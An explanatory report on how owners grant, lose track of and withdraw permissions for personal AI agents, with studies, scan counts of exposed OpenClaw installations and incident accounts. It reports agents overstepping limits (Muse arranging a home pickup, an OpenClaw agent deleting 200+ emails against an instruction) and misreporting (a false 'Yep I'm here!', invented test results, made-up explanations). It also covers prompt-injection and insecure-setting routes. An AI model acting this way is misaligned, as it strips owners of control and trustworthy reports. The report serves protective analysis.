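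A real product would also have to work out which rule applies to each action. Yan did this for the participants by sorting the 18 actions by hand. In a separate test, a language model sorted 120 real software tools by reading their descriptions. When a "never" rule was simulated for each type of action, the model's sorting let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A "never delete" rule may therefore miss some tools that delete, although the error rate could be lower in ordinary use because many of the tested tools were deliberately difficult.

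### Why these people caught more than the professional testers

The people who judged every action caught 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's professional testers. They turned down only about 6% of the required actions, so they weren't just refusing more of everything. Under favourable conditions, people with no software background can therefore tell unwanted actions from useful ones.

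The conditions favoured the participants. "Read your private messages" is much easier to judge than a typed command, and with only 18 prompts, participants had little time to tire. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, whereas the testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Research on rare targets suggests that this rarity alone would make the testers miss more.

Yan's participants also had no task besides supervising. Their instructions compared the job to "supervising a new assistant", while the testers were trying to complete coding work. Before the simulated day, Yan's participants had answered questions about whether an assistant should buy an optional pass or read private messages without being asked, which put those actions on their minds.

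Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. The studies also measured different things, since an unrequested insurance policy is much less alarming than a clearly dangerous command. An owner may get equally clear wording and few prompts a day, but overreach will probably be far rarer than seven actions in 18, so she will likely catch less than 60% of it.

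### How rules loosen with use

Yan's participants wrote their rules for one short day. Programmers who keep their rules for months seem to make them much looser. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had created a rule that let some typed commands run without a permission prompt. In 5% of cases the rule allowed any command, and in another 43% it was nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program.

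The share of users with these rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Programmers see many more prompts than a household owner would, so they have more reason to loosen their rules. Still, each prompt is a small nuisance for the owner too, and one who starts with "ask" may well switch to "allow" after twenty harmless requests.

### Learning the owner's choices

Software could instead infer the rules from decisions the owner has already made. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues had about 200 people answer 20 questions each on what data an imagined assistant could share with other software. For each piece of data, participants could answer "always" or "never", or give a yes or no for that occasion and have the assistant ask again next time.

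The researchers then tried to predict the answers. They gave a language model some of the person's previous decisions, along with her age, education and attitudes to privacy and AI. A second program looked for people who had made similar choices and passed its most confident predictions to the language model as suggestions.

The combined system was right 85.1% of the time. Always predicting "share" would have been right 69% of the time, because people agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions used. The system would have released 15.2% of the data that people had refused to share. It was right 94.4% of the time when it decided only the 26% of requests where it was most confident, but the owner would still have to decide the other three-quarters.

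A new owner would get less benefit at first. With no previous decisions to learn from, the system was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always predicting "share". With one to four earlier answers, it was right 77.7% of the time. Some people remained hard to predict because their choices varied widely between areas of life, and for one of them the system was right 49% of the time.

These figures also leave out many of the hardest cases. Wu and colleagues tested the system only on "always" or "never" answers, which were roughly 45% of the total. In the rest, people wanted the assistant to ask again, much like Yan's participants with their "ask" rules.

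A correct prediction can also be bad for the owner, because the system learns her mistakes along with her preferences. At least once, 97% of participants shared data that the task didn't need. When people wrongly believed data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since the approvals may come from fatigue. A system that learned from Yan's rule writers might infer that most of them didn't mind an assistant reading their private messages.

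An attacker could try to influence what the system learns by planting text that could gradually lead it to treat a harmful request as normal. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* quotes an outside expert, Sathianathan, who warns of this "permission drift through prompt injection".

Yan suggests a more limited use of past decisions. If an owner keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule for that recipient and continue to ask about everyone else. The owner would confirm the rule before it took effect. She could still confirm it carelessly, but a mistake would affect only messages to that person.

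### Rules about the outcome of one task

A rule can also be narrow because it belongs to a single task. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the user told the agent to send the auditor "summary totals only". A general rule about sending files can't express this, because the agent is supposed to send the auditor a file. The system behind the researchers' approval display can also enforce the user's restriction without prompting her.

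Its separate record of the agent's calls also tracks which files the agent made from which others, and links report.csv to the raw invoice rows. Before the agent sends the file, the system checks the file's origin against the user's restriction. It classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if the record is incomplete, unknown. In the test, it blocked both violations and unknowns.

Hossain and colleagues tested this on two small language models, with 120 runs per model in which an attacker had planted instructions. Without the system, one model carried out a forbidden action in 52 runs and the other in 58. With it, those numbers fell to 6 and 7. Each model completed only four fewer of its 120 harmless runs when the system was in place.

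Removing the comparison with the user's own restriction cut the system's detection of violations that depended on earlier steps from 86% to 38% and raised its false alarms from 5 to 15 in 120. General warnings about sensitive actions did not make up for losing that comparison.

But the user has to think of the restriction before she starts the task, whereas here the researchers supplied it. The system also needs a complete record of what the agent does. When part of the record was missing, blocking every unknown action reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. A household agent that works through many companies' websites and apps could leave many gaps in that record.

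Even good rules will sometimes depend on what the owner knows. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email asking an agent to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and perhaps only the owner can tell.

Janus is a test system for comparing ways to involve users in permission decisions. Brigham and colleagues used it to test six designs in three scenarios, with software simulating three kinds of user. They found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that AI help could make the decisions less tiring, but no design was best in every situation. One design turned a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the results showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one.

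Researchers can use simulated users to compare many designs cheaply, and some simulated users can imitate fatigue. But they can't show how real people will choose, and in Yan's experiment people's choices cancelled the advantage of having rules.

### What people could actually set in 2026

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions. Many tried to save the user effort, to state rules in a mathematically precise form, or to enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgement. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which an owner would need to do whenever her circumstances changed.

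Withdrawing a permission can be difficult. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes one of the 21 systems, which turns a sentence such as "grant access to calendar for July" into a precise permission for the user to check. If two of her permissions overlap, deleting one may not end the access, because the other can still cover it. The user has to keep track of such overlaps herself.

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, using accounts created for the purpose. They gave each agent whatever access it allowed, asked it to do tasks under the different settings, and then withdrew the access to see whether it stopped.

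The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". When set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking. The browser's log recorded that the action needed no approval, and when the researchers asked Claude why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. They concluded that an AI model sometimes reviewed actions in the user's place without telling her. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen that setting would reasonably expect to be asked first.

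The researchers found no way to withdraw access to a folder from within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on a computer. A new session started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again if reopened. As far as they could tell, a user could permanently remove access only by changing the computer's own settings, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

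In ordinary chat, OpenAI's ChatGPT asked for approval every time an action needed permission, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, by contrast, controlled a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser, and could open Gmail without asking. OpenAI's Codex had a clearly labelled automatic reviewer that was off by default, but users could only switch it on for all tools in a session, not for individual ones.

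The researchers couldn't see inside these products, so they inferred how the permissions worked from the agents' behaviour. The products have also changed since. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automatic review by a model would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The researchers had found such review happening in those apps without notice. It is unclear from the announcement whether "Needs approval" now always produces a prompt, or whether people can withdraw a folder permission from an old Cowork session.

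Michael and Roesner didn't test Muse, Dots or Google's agent. Muse lets an owner limit a permission to a single task or period, which is closer to the narrow rules Yan recommends. An owner can check whether such a limit works by repeating the researchers' test with a harmless task. She withdraws the permission, reopens an old session and asks the agent to do the task again.

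## How often do owners set up an agent unsafely?

Nobody has measured how often ordinary owners make unsafe choices when setting up a personal agent. The closest evidence comes from counts of OpenClaw installations that strangers could reach over the internet in early 2026, and from Anthropic's data on Claude Code users' settings.

### What an owner decides at set-up

An owner has to decide who can reach her agent. In OpenClaw, a program called the gateway receives commands for the agent, and the owner controls the gateway through a web page. If the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, strangers elsewhere can't open that page. If it accepts them from the whole internet, anyone who finds the address can try to get in.

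MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks, reports that in January a security researcher found hundreds of these control pages online. The researcher could read the credentials for connected apps in the agent's configuration file. The researcher also gained full control of the container, the closed-off part of the computer where the agent ran, by typing instructions into the agent's chat window.

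The owner also decides which passwords and access tokens the agent holds for her accounts, and these determine how much an intruder gains. According to OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage*, the software stores some access tokens unencrypted in its configuration folder, so anyone who obtains a backup of that folder may get into the accounts too. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of OpenClaw users' posts about the software, found that users decided what the agent could access when they installed it rather than during a task. One user ran the agent on a rented server so that it couldn't reach the files at home.

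Add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills, can run code with the agent's permissions, so a harmful one can read or send whatever the agent can. If the owner also lets some actions skip review, a mistake or a planted instruction can take effect before she knows about it.

Finally, the owner has to install updates. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious website steal the owner's login token and take over the agent after a single click. Techzine reports that the attack worked even when the gateway accepted only local connections, so owners who had set that restriction were still at risk until they installed the 29 January version.

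People who use Muse, Dots or Google's agent make fewer of these decisions, because the company runs the computer and updates the software. They still choose which accounts to connect and what the agent may do without asking. The counts of exposed installations cover people who run the software themselves, who are probably more technical than the typical owner. OpenClaw's creator warned that "most non-techies should not install this".

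### How many installations could strangers reach?

Most reports repeat counts from three security companies, each of which searched differently. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a search for web pages with one of the software's two earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot, in the title. The project had changed its name to OpenClaw the day before the count, so the search probably missed installations that already showed the new name.

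Cruz reports in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that Bitsight scanned the whole internet daily for 13 days, checking the port (a numbered channel) that OpenClaw normally uses. Bitsight then counted every distinct installation it had seen, including any that someone tried for an afternoon and deleted.

SecurityScorecard searched for exposed OpenClaw systems by looking for the icon on OpenClaw's control page and for related names in website certificates and address records. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported how many internet addresses the company found, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported how many installations were at those addresses. Three days later, Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover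 risk* (2026) reported a much higher figure.

| Scan by | Reported by | Date in 2026 | Count | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages with an older name |
| Bitsight | Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Distinct installations seen at any time in the period |
| SecurityScorecard | SiliconANGLE | 9 February | 28,663 | Internet addresses |
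| SecurityScorecard | Infosecurity Magazine | Same scan | 40,214 | Installations at those addresses |
| SecurityScorecard | Constantinescu | 12 February | Over 135,000 | Installations, after further scanning |

The last three rows all trace back to one company, SecurityScorecard. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the company found more than 40,000 installations in the first 24 hours and that the number kept growing. The company updated a public dashboard every 15 minutes, so writers who checked it at different times would have reported different totals. New owners explain part of the growth, since Censys had recorded a rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 installations in less than a week. A new scan also keeps finding installations that were already online, which may explain some of the rest.

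Later figures are second-hand and harder to trace. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 reachable installations in late March, over 15,000 of them open to a known takeover method. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, from AI Insight Log, describes a public list with 250,586 entries, but it isn't clear whether the list drops installations that have gone offline. These figures can't establish whether exposure rose or fell after February.

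### Why the counts don't give a rate

We don't know how many owners there are, so we can't calculate what share of them expose their agents. OpenClaw doesn't require registration, and these scans miss the many installations that people reach through protected tunnels. The project had more than 100,000 stars (bookmarks) on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and two million visitors in one week. Censys' count is 22% of the number of stars and 1% of the number of visitors, but neither percentage is an exposure rate, because people can star or visit the project without installing it.

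The counts also include many installations that a stranger could find but not control. Censys reports that most of those it saw still required a login token. TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* overlooked this distinction in its headline, which said OpenClaw agents were giving hackers "full control of 28,000+ systems".

A login page on the public internet is still a risk. Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a password. He also quotes people who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers ignored the AI model and tried to get around the login.

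SecurityScorecard tried to estimate how many installations an attacker could take over, and flagged 12,812 as vulnerable. That is 32% of the installations in its early scan, or 45% of the addresses. SecurityScorecard gives 35.4% on another page, and SiliconANGLE reports that 63% of deployments were exploitable. Updates to the dashboard may explain some of the differences, but the published figures don't share a clear definition or a common total.

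Some of the exposed agents may also have posed little risk. Bitsight found installations in healthcare, finance and government, but most were at technology companies, a category that includes the hosting firms where anyone can rent a server for $5 to experiment. An experimental agent with no connected accounts is much less dangerous than one with access to somebody's email. Conversely, an agent that no scan can find may have far too many credentials.

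*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted reported OpenClaw security problems by type. Access problems, such as weak logins and agents exceeding their permissions, made up 35.3% of the weaknesses, and exposure made up 18.4%. One person complained that the agent "started to send messages in my Discord and Instagram" without permission. These are shares of reported weaknesses, so they also don't show what share of owners had any of them.

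### Was the default unsafe, or did owners change it?

The developers are mostly responsible for the exposed installations in these counts if the software was exposed by default, but owners bear more of the responsibility if they had to change a setting first. SiliconANGLE, summarising SecurityScorecard's report, wrote that OpenClaw accepts connections from every network "out of the box", while Censys wrote that it listens only locally by default. Each description fits some installations, because the default depends on how the owner installs the software.

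On an ordinary computer, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from that computer. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* gives this as the current setting, and *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026) found the same default in a version from early February. That analysis is sympathetic to the project, but it quotes the line of code that sets the default. It also found that this version would not start with a setting that allowed connections from other computers unless the owner had configured a password or token, a check the developers had tightened on 26 January.

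With Docker, a popular tool that runs a program inside a container, "local" means only inside that container, so the owner's browser, which is outside, can't reach the agent. OpenClaw's *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat* describes this problem and lists the wider setting as one workaround. The project's Docker set-up script chooses the wider setting automatically, and OpenClaw's manual instructions include a command that does the same. OpenClaw's *Security* now calls containers a deliberate exception to its otherwise "conservative defaults".

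On a rented server with a public address, the wider setting can make the agent's control page visible to everyone. At home, a router will usually keep strangers out even with the same setting. A firewall may not help, because Docker can route traffic past the ordinary firewall rules unless the owner adds a separate set of rules. An owner without training could easily believe she had blocked access when she hadn't.

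Owners who installed OpenClaw without Docker had to change a setting to make their setup unsafe, but the software and online advice often led them to do so. In the usual case Cruz describes, the set-up program asks where the gateway should listen, and an owner who wants to use her agent from anywhere picks the wider option. When she opens the gateway's page from another computer, she gets an error message instead, which names a setting called "allowInsecureAuth" that gets past the block. She turns it on to load the page.

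Other owners kept the local setting but put a proxy, a program that forwards outside traffic, in front of the gateway. The gateway treated every visitor as someone at the owner's own computer, which could let them in without a login. According to its current documentation, OpenClaw no longer treats forwarded traffic as local in this way.

Some unsafe settings came from guides. E2B, a hosting company, published a quick-start guide that turns on the insecure login option, disables the check on which device is connecting and selects the wider setting. The script uses "my-gateway-token" as the login token unless the owner supplies her own. Someone who copies it may never realise she has made these choices.

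In other cases the developers were more clearly at fault. Before version 2026.1.8, an agent connected to a messaging app could be open to anyone if its owner had not listed approved senders, according to OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026). The new default gives unknown senders a code that the owner has to approve. GitLab also lists a flaw in one messaging connection that let messages coming through a proxy bypass the password an owner had set.

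On an ordinary installation, the control page became public only after an owner changed something, but on Docker, the project's own files made much of that change. The published scans don't separate ordinary from Docker installations, so nobody can divide the 21,639 or the 135,000 between them. People appear to have copied the same set-ups, since SecurityScorecard found 45% of exposed installations on Alibaba Cloud and 24.5% on DigitalOcean, two large hosting services. Censys warns that its own figure for Alibaba, at least 30%, may partly reflect what its scans can detect.

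OpenClaw has since become stricter. OpenClaw's *Changelog* records that in February the installer began creating a login token automatically. The gateway now rejects blank passwords and example passwords from published guides. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway*, owners can still switch the login off for local use, but the set-up program doesn't offer that option.

### Installations running old versions

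SecurityScorecard's scan also roughly indicates how many owners had updated. About ten days after the project adopted the name OpenClaw, only 22% of the exposed installations showed it, while 39.5% still showed Clawdbot and 38.5% Moltbot. The 78% with older names probably lacked at least some of January's security fixes.

These percentages have a known denominator, but it includes only exposed installations. People who leave a control page public may well be slower to update than other owners. Ten days is also a short time for someone who runs the agent as a hobby and doesn't follow security news.

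Neglected updates may not be the only reason some owners run old versions. Cruz reports that the number of Moltbot installations kept rising after the project dropped that name, and Bitsight couldn't find out why. Some people may have followed outdated instructions and installed an old version to begin with.

### Harmful add-ons

An OpenClaw skill usually combines a program with a plain-language description of how the agent should use it. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that anyone with a GitHub account could publish one on ClawHub, the project's add-on store. An owner who can't read code has to judge a skill by its description and popularity.

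Attackers took advantage of this within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular. Fortune (2026) cites a report by OpenSourceMalware, which found 14 fake skills uploaded within days. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected computers. The security company Koi counted 341 malicious skills in a report that SANS Internet Storm Center lists among its sources. The two companies may have searched differently, so the numbers don't show how quickly the problem grew.

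They also don't show how many owners installed a harmful skill. One fake skill at the top of the store does more damage than hundreds that nobody downloads. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, reports that somebody had promoted a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" to first place, and that Cisco researchers found it secretly sent data to an outside server. An owner who sensibly chose the most popular skill could have picked this one.

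An owner can also hand over the decision about which skills to install without quite noticing. The second most downloaded skill on ClawHub allowed the agent to find and install other skills by itself. An owner who installed it had in effect approved skills she had never heard of, including ones that did not yet exist.

In a test release at the end of March, OpenClaw (2026) began to block add-ons by default when its scan found dangerous code or failed to run. The owner can override the block with a command that includes the words "dangerously force unsafe install". By August, according to OpenClaw, an update that would give an add-on new powers also needed the owner's approval. These checks make it harder to install a harmful skill by accident. But *VeriGrey* points out that scanners examine a skill without the agent that will use it, so they can miss problems that appear only when the two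 work together.

### How many programmers switch off the checks?

The best available rate with a proper denominator comes from Anthropic's June 2026 data, in which 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule that skipped some approval prompts. If the figures for the broadest rules are also shares of all active users, which is the most natural reading, 48% had let the agent run almost anything. That would mean about 97% of those who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection.

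Rules are only one way to avoid prompts. About 62% of users had either switched to a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. That figure combines a drastic choice with a fairly mild one, since a person may click "don't ask again" for a single harmless command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. The share of people who work this way could be quite different, because people who use Claude Code all day contribute many more sessions than occasional users.

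Not all of these settings are unsafe. A programmer may switch off the checks inside a container that holds nothing valuable, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions ran in such containers. The figures also predate August, when the company made automatic review the default on several plans. In that mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest rules until the user switches to another mode.

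Most of these users are developers, and it is hard to say whether household owners would do better or worse. A household owner sees fewer prompts and so has less reason to switch them off, but she is less likely to realise what a broad rule permits or to know how to contain any damage.

### No study of non-experts at set-up

No published study appears to have watched people without technical training set up a personal agent and then checked the result. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) comes close, because it had students use OpenClaw for five tasks in sessions of about 45 minutes. But the researchers had configured the agent beforehand, with a test email account and invented documents, so the students made none of the decisions about access. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains the dangers of excessive privileges and poor configuration to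 such users, but doesn't measure how often either occurs.

Yan's experiment offers a small clue, because its non-expert participants rarely chose "allow" when they wrote their rules. But they were choosing among three clearly worded options. Nobody asked them which network the gateway should listen on, or showed them an error message that they could clear with an insecure setting.

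## What can the owner notice, stop and undo when the agent works unattended?

In 2026, two people publicly described how their agents had acted against their wishes. One had allowed his agent to do more than he realised, and the other's agent didn't follow her instruction.

### The Marketplace pickup

Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, wanted to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Fortune's version of an Associated Press story, reports that Robb let Muse deal with the buyers as an experiment and to avoid bargaining.

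According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), the seller had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Muse could send replies without prompting him again. He assumed Muse would still ask him before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit.

Muse negotiated with a Marketplace buyer, accepted what Robb later called a "lowball price", gave the buyer Robb's address and agreed to a pickup. Robb was not at home. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) takes the timeline from a screenshot of Muse's message to Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and wrote several times. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse also sent him an apology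 from Robb's account.

Robb said he learned what had happened late that night, and that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

David Singleton of Meta's Muse team replied that when the company had investigated similar reports, it had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions" and that Muse had correctly asked for permission. He was describing other cases. Sood (2026) pointed out at the time, in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, that neither Singleton's reply nor Robb's screenshots settled whether Muse had exceeded its permission or used one it already had.

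Robb later reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that his "Allow Always" permission covered a reply template containing the address. Meta found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes. Robb said the company planned to make the permission prompt clearer.

By then the two sides disagreed mainly about what permission to reply should include. The software apparently applied the setting as Meta had designed it. But Robb hadn't asked for a visit and didn't know he was allowing one, so Muse overreached by arranging the pickup, even if no control failed. Arntz (2026), in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit its owner to a meeting. Singleton's account of the earlier cases is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if Muse had permission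 each time, other owners had been surprised by things they had already allowed.

The permission doesn't explain everything that went wrong. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Muse apparently offered another of Robb's items for $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error.

The table lists the evening's events in order, with what might have changed the outcome at each point. The last column is inferred from the published timeline.

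| Point in the sequence | What Robb knew | What could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robb chooses "Allow Always" | Replies would go out automatically | A prompt stating that replies could include his address |
| Muse accepts the offer | Nothing | A second confirmation of the price and the pickup |
| Muse sends the address | Nothing | A second confirmation, since a later notice couldn't recall the address |
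| The buyer is on his way | Nothing | A notice, early enough for Robb to cancel or go home |
| The buyer arrives at 9:15 | At most, a late question from Muse | An urgent notice, with up to 23 minutes left to answer him |
| Muse replies at 9:27 | The same | A rule against automatic replies about where Robb is |
| The buyer leaves at 9:38 | Robb finds out late that night | Nothing, except an apology |

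Delaying the message would have helped only if Muse had also told Robb about it. Otherwise, the buyer would have received the address anyway, only later. A second confirmation would have come before anything irreversible happened, but Robb could have approved it carelessly, as many of Yan's participants did with their prompts. Arntz suggests meeting in a public place, which would have limited the harm even if Robb had noticed nothing, because Muse wouldn't have had a home address to reveal.

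### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", knew far more about AI than a typical owner. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told her OpenClaw agent to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", and "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox where little was at stake. When she connected it to her larger main inbox in February, it deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for her approval.

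Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post and described her screenshots. The agent ran a series of commands, including a "nuclear option" to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Yue asked what was going on and repeatedly tried to stop it, but she couldn't do so from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) attributes the failure to compaction. A model works from a limited amount of text, called its context, which holds the owner's instructions, the conversation and the results of tool calls. A large inbox produces many results, and when the context is nearly full, the software replaces older parts with a shorter summary. The model loses whatever the summary leaves out, which in this case included the instruction to wait. The test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction,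 so weeks of success there revealed little about how the agent would handle the real one.

A model can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context. Zhong and colleagues found unfollowed instructions in 56 of their 290 reports about coding agents. In 38 of those reports, the model didn't follow an instruction it still had, and in 28, compaction had removed the instruction. Some reports are in both groups. A model that followed instructions more reliably would help with the instructions still in its context, but it couldn't follow those that compaction had removed.

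An enforced limit doesn't depend on the model's context, because other software stores and checks the limit. If Yue had given the agent a login that could read mail but not delete it, the model could still have lost her instruction and issued the same delete commands, but the mail service would have refused them.

Enforced limits can still have gaps. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, restrictions on an agent's built-in tools didn't cover the commands it could type. An agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool could still delete it with a typed command. Owners also remove limits themselves. One programmer switched off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

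Robb first tried telling Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him, an instruction much like Yue's. Withdrawing "Allow Always" would have been safer, because it wouldn't have relied on the model remembering what he said. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

### What logs and summaries reveal

Techlicious reports that, according to Meta, Muse notifies its owner before anything sensitive happens. If the software doesn't classify an action as sensitive, the owner finds out about it only by opening the agent's activity record. Muse wrote to the buyer from Robb's account, so he could presumably have read the conversation at any time that evening, but he had no reason to look.

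Many owners will read the agent's summary instead of the log. Muse's message to Robb was a fairly good summary, since it gave times and admitted that the 9:27 reply was false. It also roughly matches the account EconoTimes cites from the Guardian, which reviewed the messages and reported that the buyer waited about 20 minutes.

Coding agents have often been much less forthcoming. Zhong and colleagues examined the reports of actual damage or demonstrated attacks in which the agent's reaction was known. In 68%, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21%, it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. Someone who relied on the agent to report damage would have heard about it in roughly one case in five.

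An agent may also invent an explanation when its owner asks what happened. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including private messages, although he hadn't given it that access. Meta replied that Muse could do this only if a user switched on both the Mac's "Full Disk Access" and a Messages connector in Muse.

In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026), a developer, tested part of this dispute. He added code to his own Mac app that tried to read the Messages database, and the system blocked it. He then tried to reach the database through another program that might have had access, but the Mac displayed a prompt, which he thought Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably doesn't read the database without permission and that it had made up its first explanation of what it did. His test can't establish which permissions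 were on in Aten's Mac at the time. An owner could check that only if software other than the agent had recorded both the permissions and the agent's actions.

Failures to act are harder to notice, because they may leave no trace. Katie Paul of Reuters saw internal posts from Meta employees who tested Muse before its launch. One employee had asked it to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, silently ignored other errors and sometimes switched off the monitoring "for no apparent reason". Meta didn't comment on these incidents and may since have fixed the faults.

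If tickets go on sale at a random moment in an eight-hour day, an agent that watches for only the first 15 minutes has about a 3% chance of seeing them. Otherwise, the owner hears nothing and may reasonably assume that the tickets aren't on sale yet. A daily message confirming that the agent is still watching would help if the software based it on when the page last loaded. If the model wrote the message itself, it could report that all was well without having checked.

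People seem to notice quickly when they damage their files with an agent's help. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. But these figures probably overstate an owner's chances of noticing, because people can't report damage they never discover, and the cases where users remained unaware came from security researchers. Programmers are also more likely to be watching while their agents work. Even they sometimes missed deleted code, particularly when the deletion had made an error message disappear.

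### How long it takes to stop an agent

How much damage an agent does before it stops depends on how fast it acts and how long the owner takes to notice, reach a working control and use it. Yue noticed while her agent was still deleting emails, but she lost time getting to the computer. At one email per second, an agent would delete 200 in three minutes and 20 seconds. Robb's agent did its damage with a few messages, so a working stop button would have helped him only if he had known to press it.

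Typing "stop" into the chat is unreliable because the model may not follow the instruction. A dependable control ends the program or blocks its tool calls regardless of what the model outputs. Yue could at least reach the machine her agent ran on, but Muse runs in Meta's cloud and keeps working after its owner closes the app, so the owner depends on the controls Meta provides.

An agent may start another run after its owner stops the current one. If she stops it halfway through a bad reply but leaves its email trigger on, the next matching message can start it again. She also has to pause the trigger, and probably check whether other schedules depend on the same faulty instruction.

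The agent may still have access to her accounts after all of this. According to Paul, Muse's owners can revoke its access to an app at any time, but that only limits what it can do afterward. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent connected to a credit card can read the entire transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. OpenAI lets people turn off memory sharing between Dots and ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete information the agent has already received. An owner can ask OpenAI to delete her personal information, though her rights depend on where she lives.

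Stopping an agent doesn't cancel the plans it has made with other people either. If Robb had disconnected Muse at nine o'clock that evening without reading its messages, the buyer would still have come to the building. Robb would have needed to find the conversation and call off the visit himself.

### Which actions an owner can undo

The table sorts common errands by how easily an owner can reverse them. The sorting is a judgement and assumes that she notices within a few days.

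| Category | Examples | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Archiving an email, moving one to the trash, writing a draft, changing a private calendar entry | Restore or delete it in a few clicks |
| Costly to reverse | Buying something, cancelling a booking, accepting an offer, deleting a file that has a backup | Return it, rebook, apologise or restore the backup, possibly at some expense |
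| Irreversible | Sending a message, revealing an address or password, deleting the only copy of a file, missing a ticket sale | Limit the consequences, for instance by changing the password |

Some actions become harder to reverse over time. The owner whose agent moved her son's dentist appointment can get the old time back only if nobody else has taken it. An email in the trash is easy to restore until the mail service empties the trash. If Yue's agent only trashed her messages, as the command in her screenshot suggests, she may have been able to recover them.

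Figures on recovery are available only for files. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 31% described damage that was easy to repair, 29% described damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 40% described permanent loss. That 40% is made up of 23% in which people lost all of the affected data, such as personal files without a backup, and 17% in which they lost part of it.

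These percentages may be too pessimistic, since people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they restored in a minute. But many of the easy recoveries probably relied on version control, software programmers use to keep earlier copies of their work. A household owner rarely has that for her photographs or tax records, although some online storage services keep old versions.

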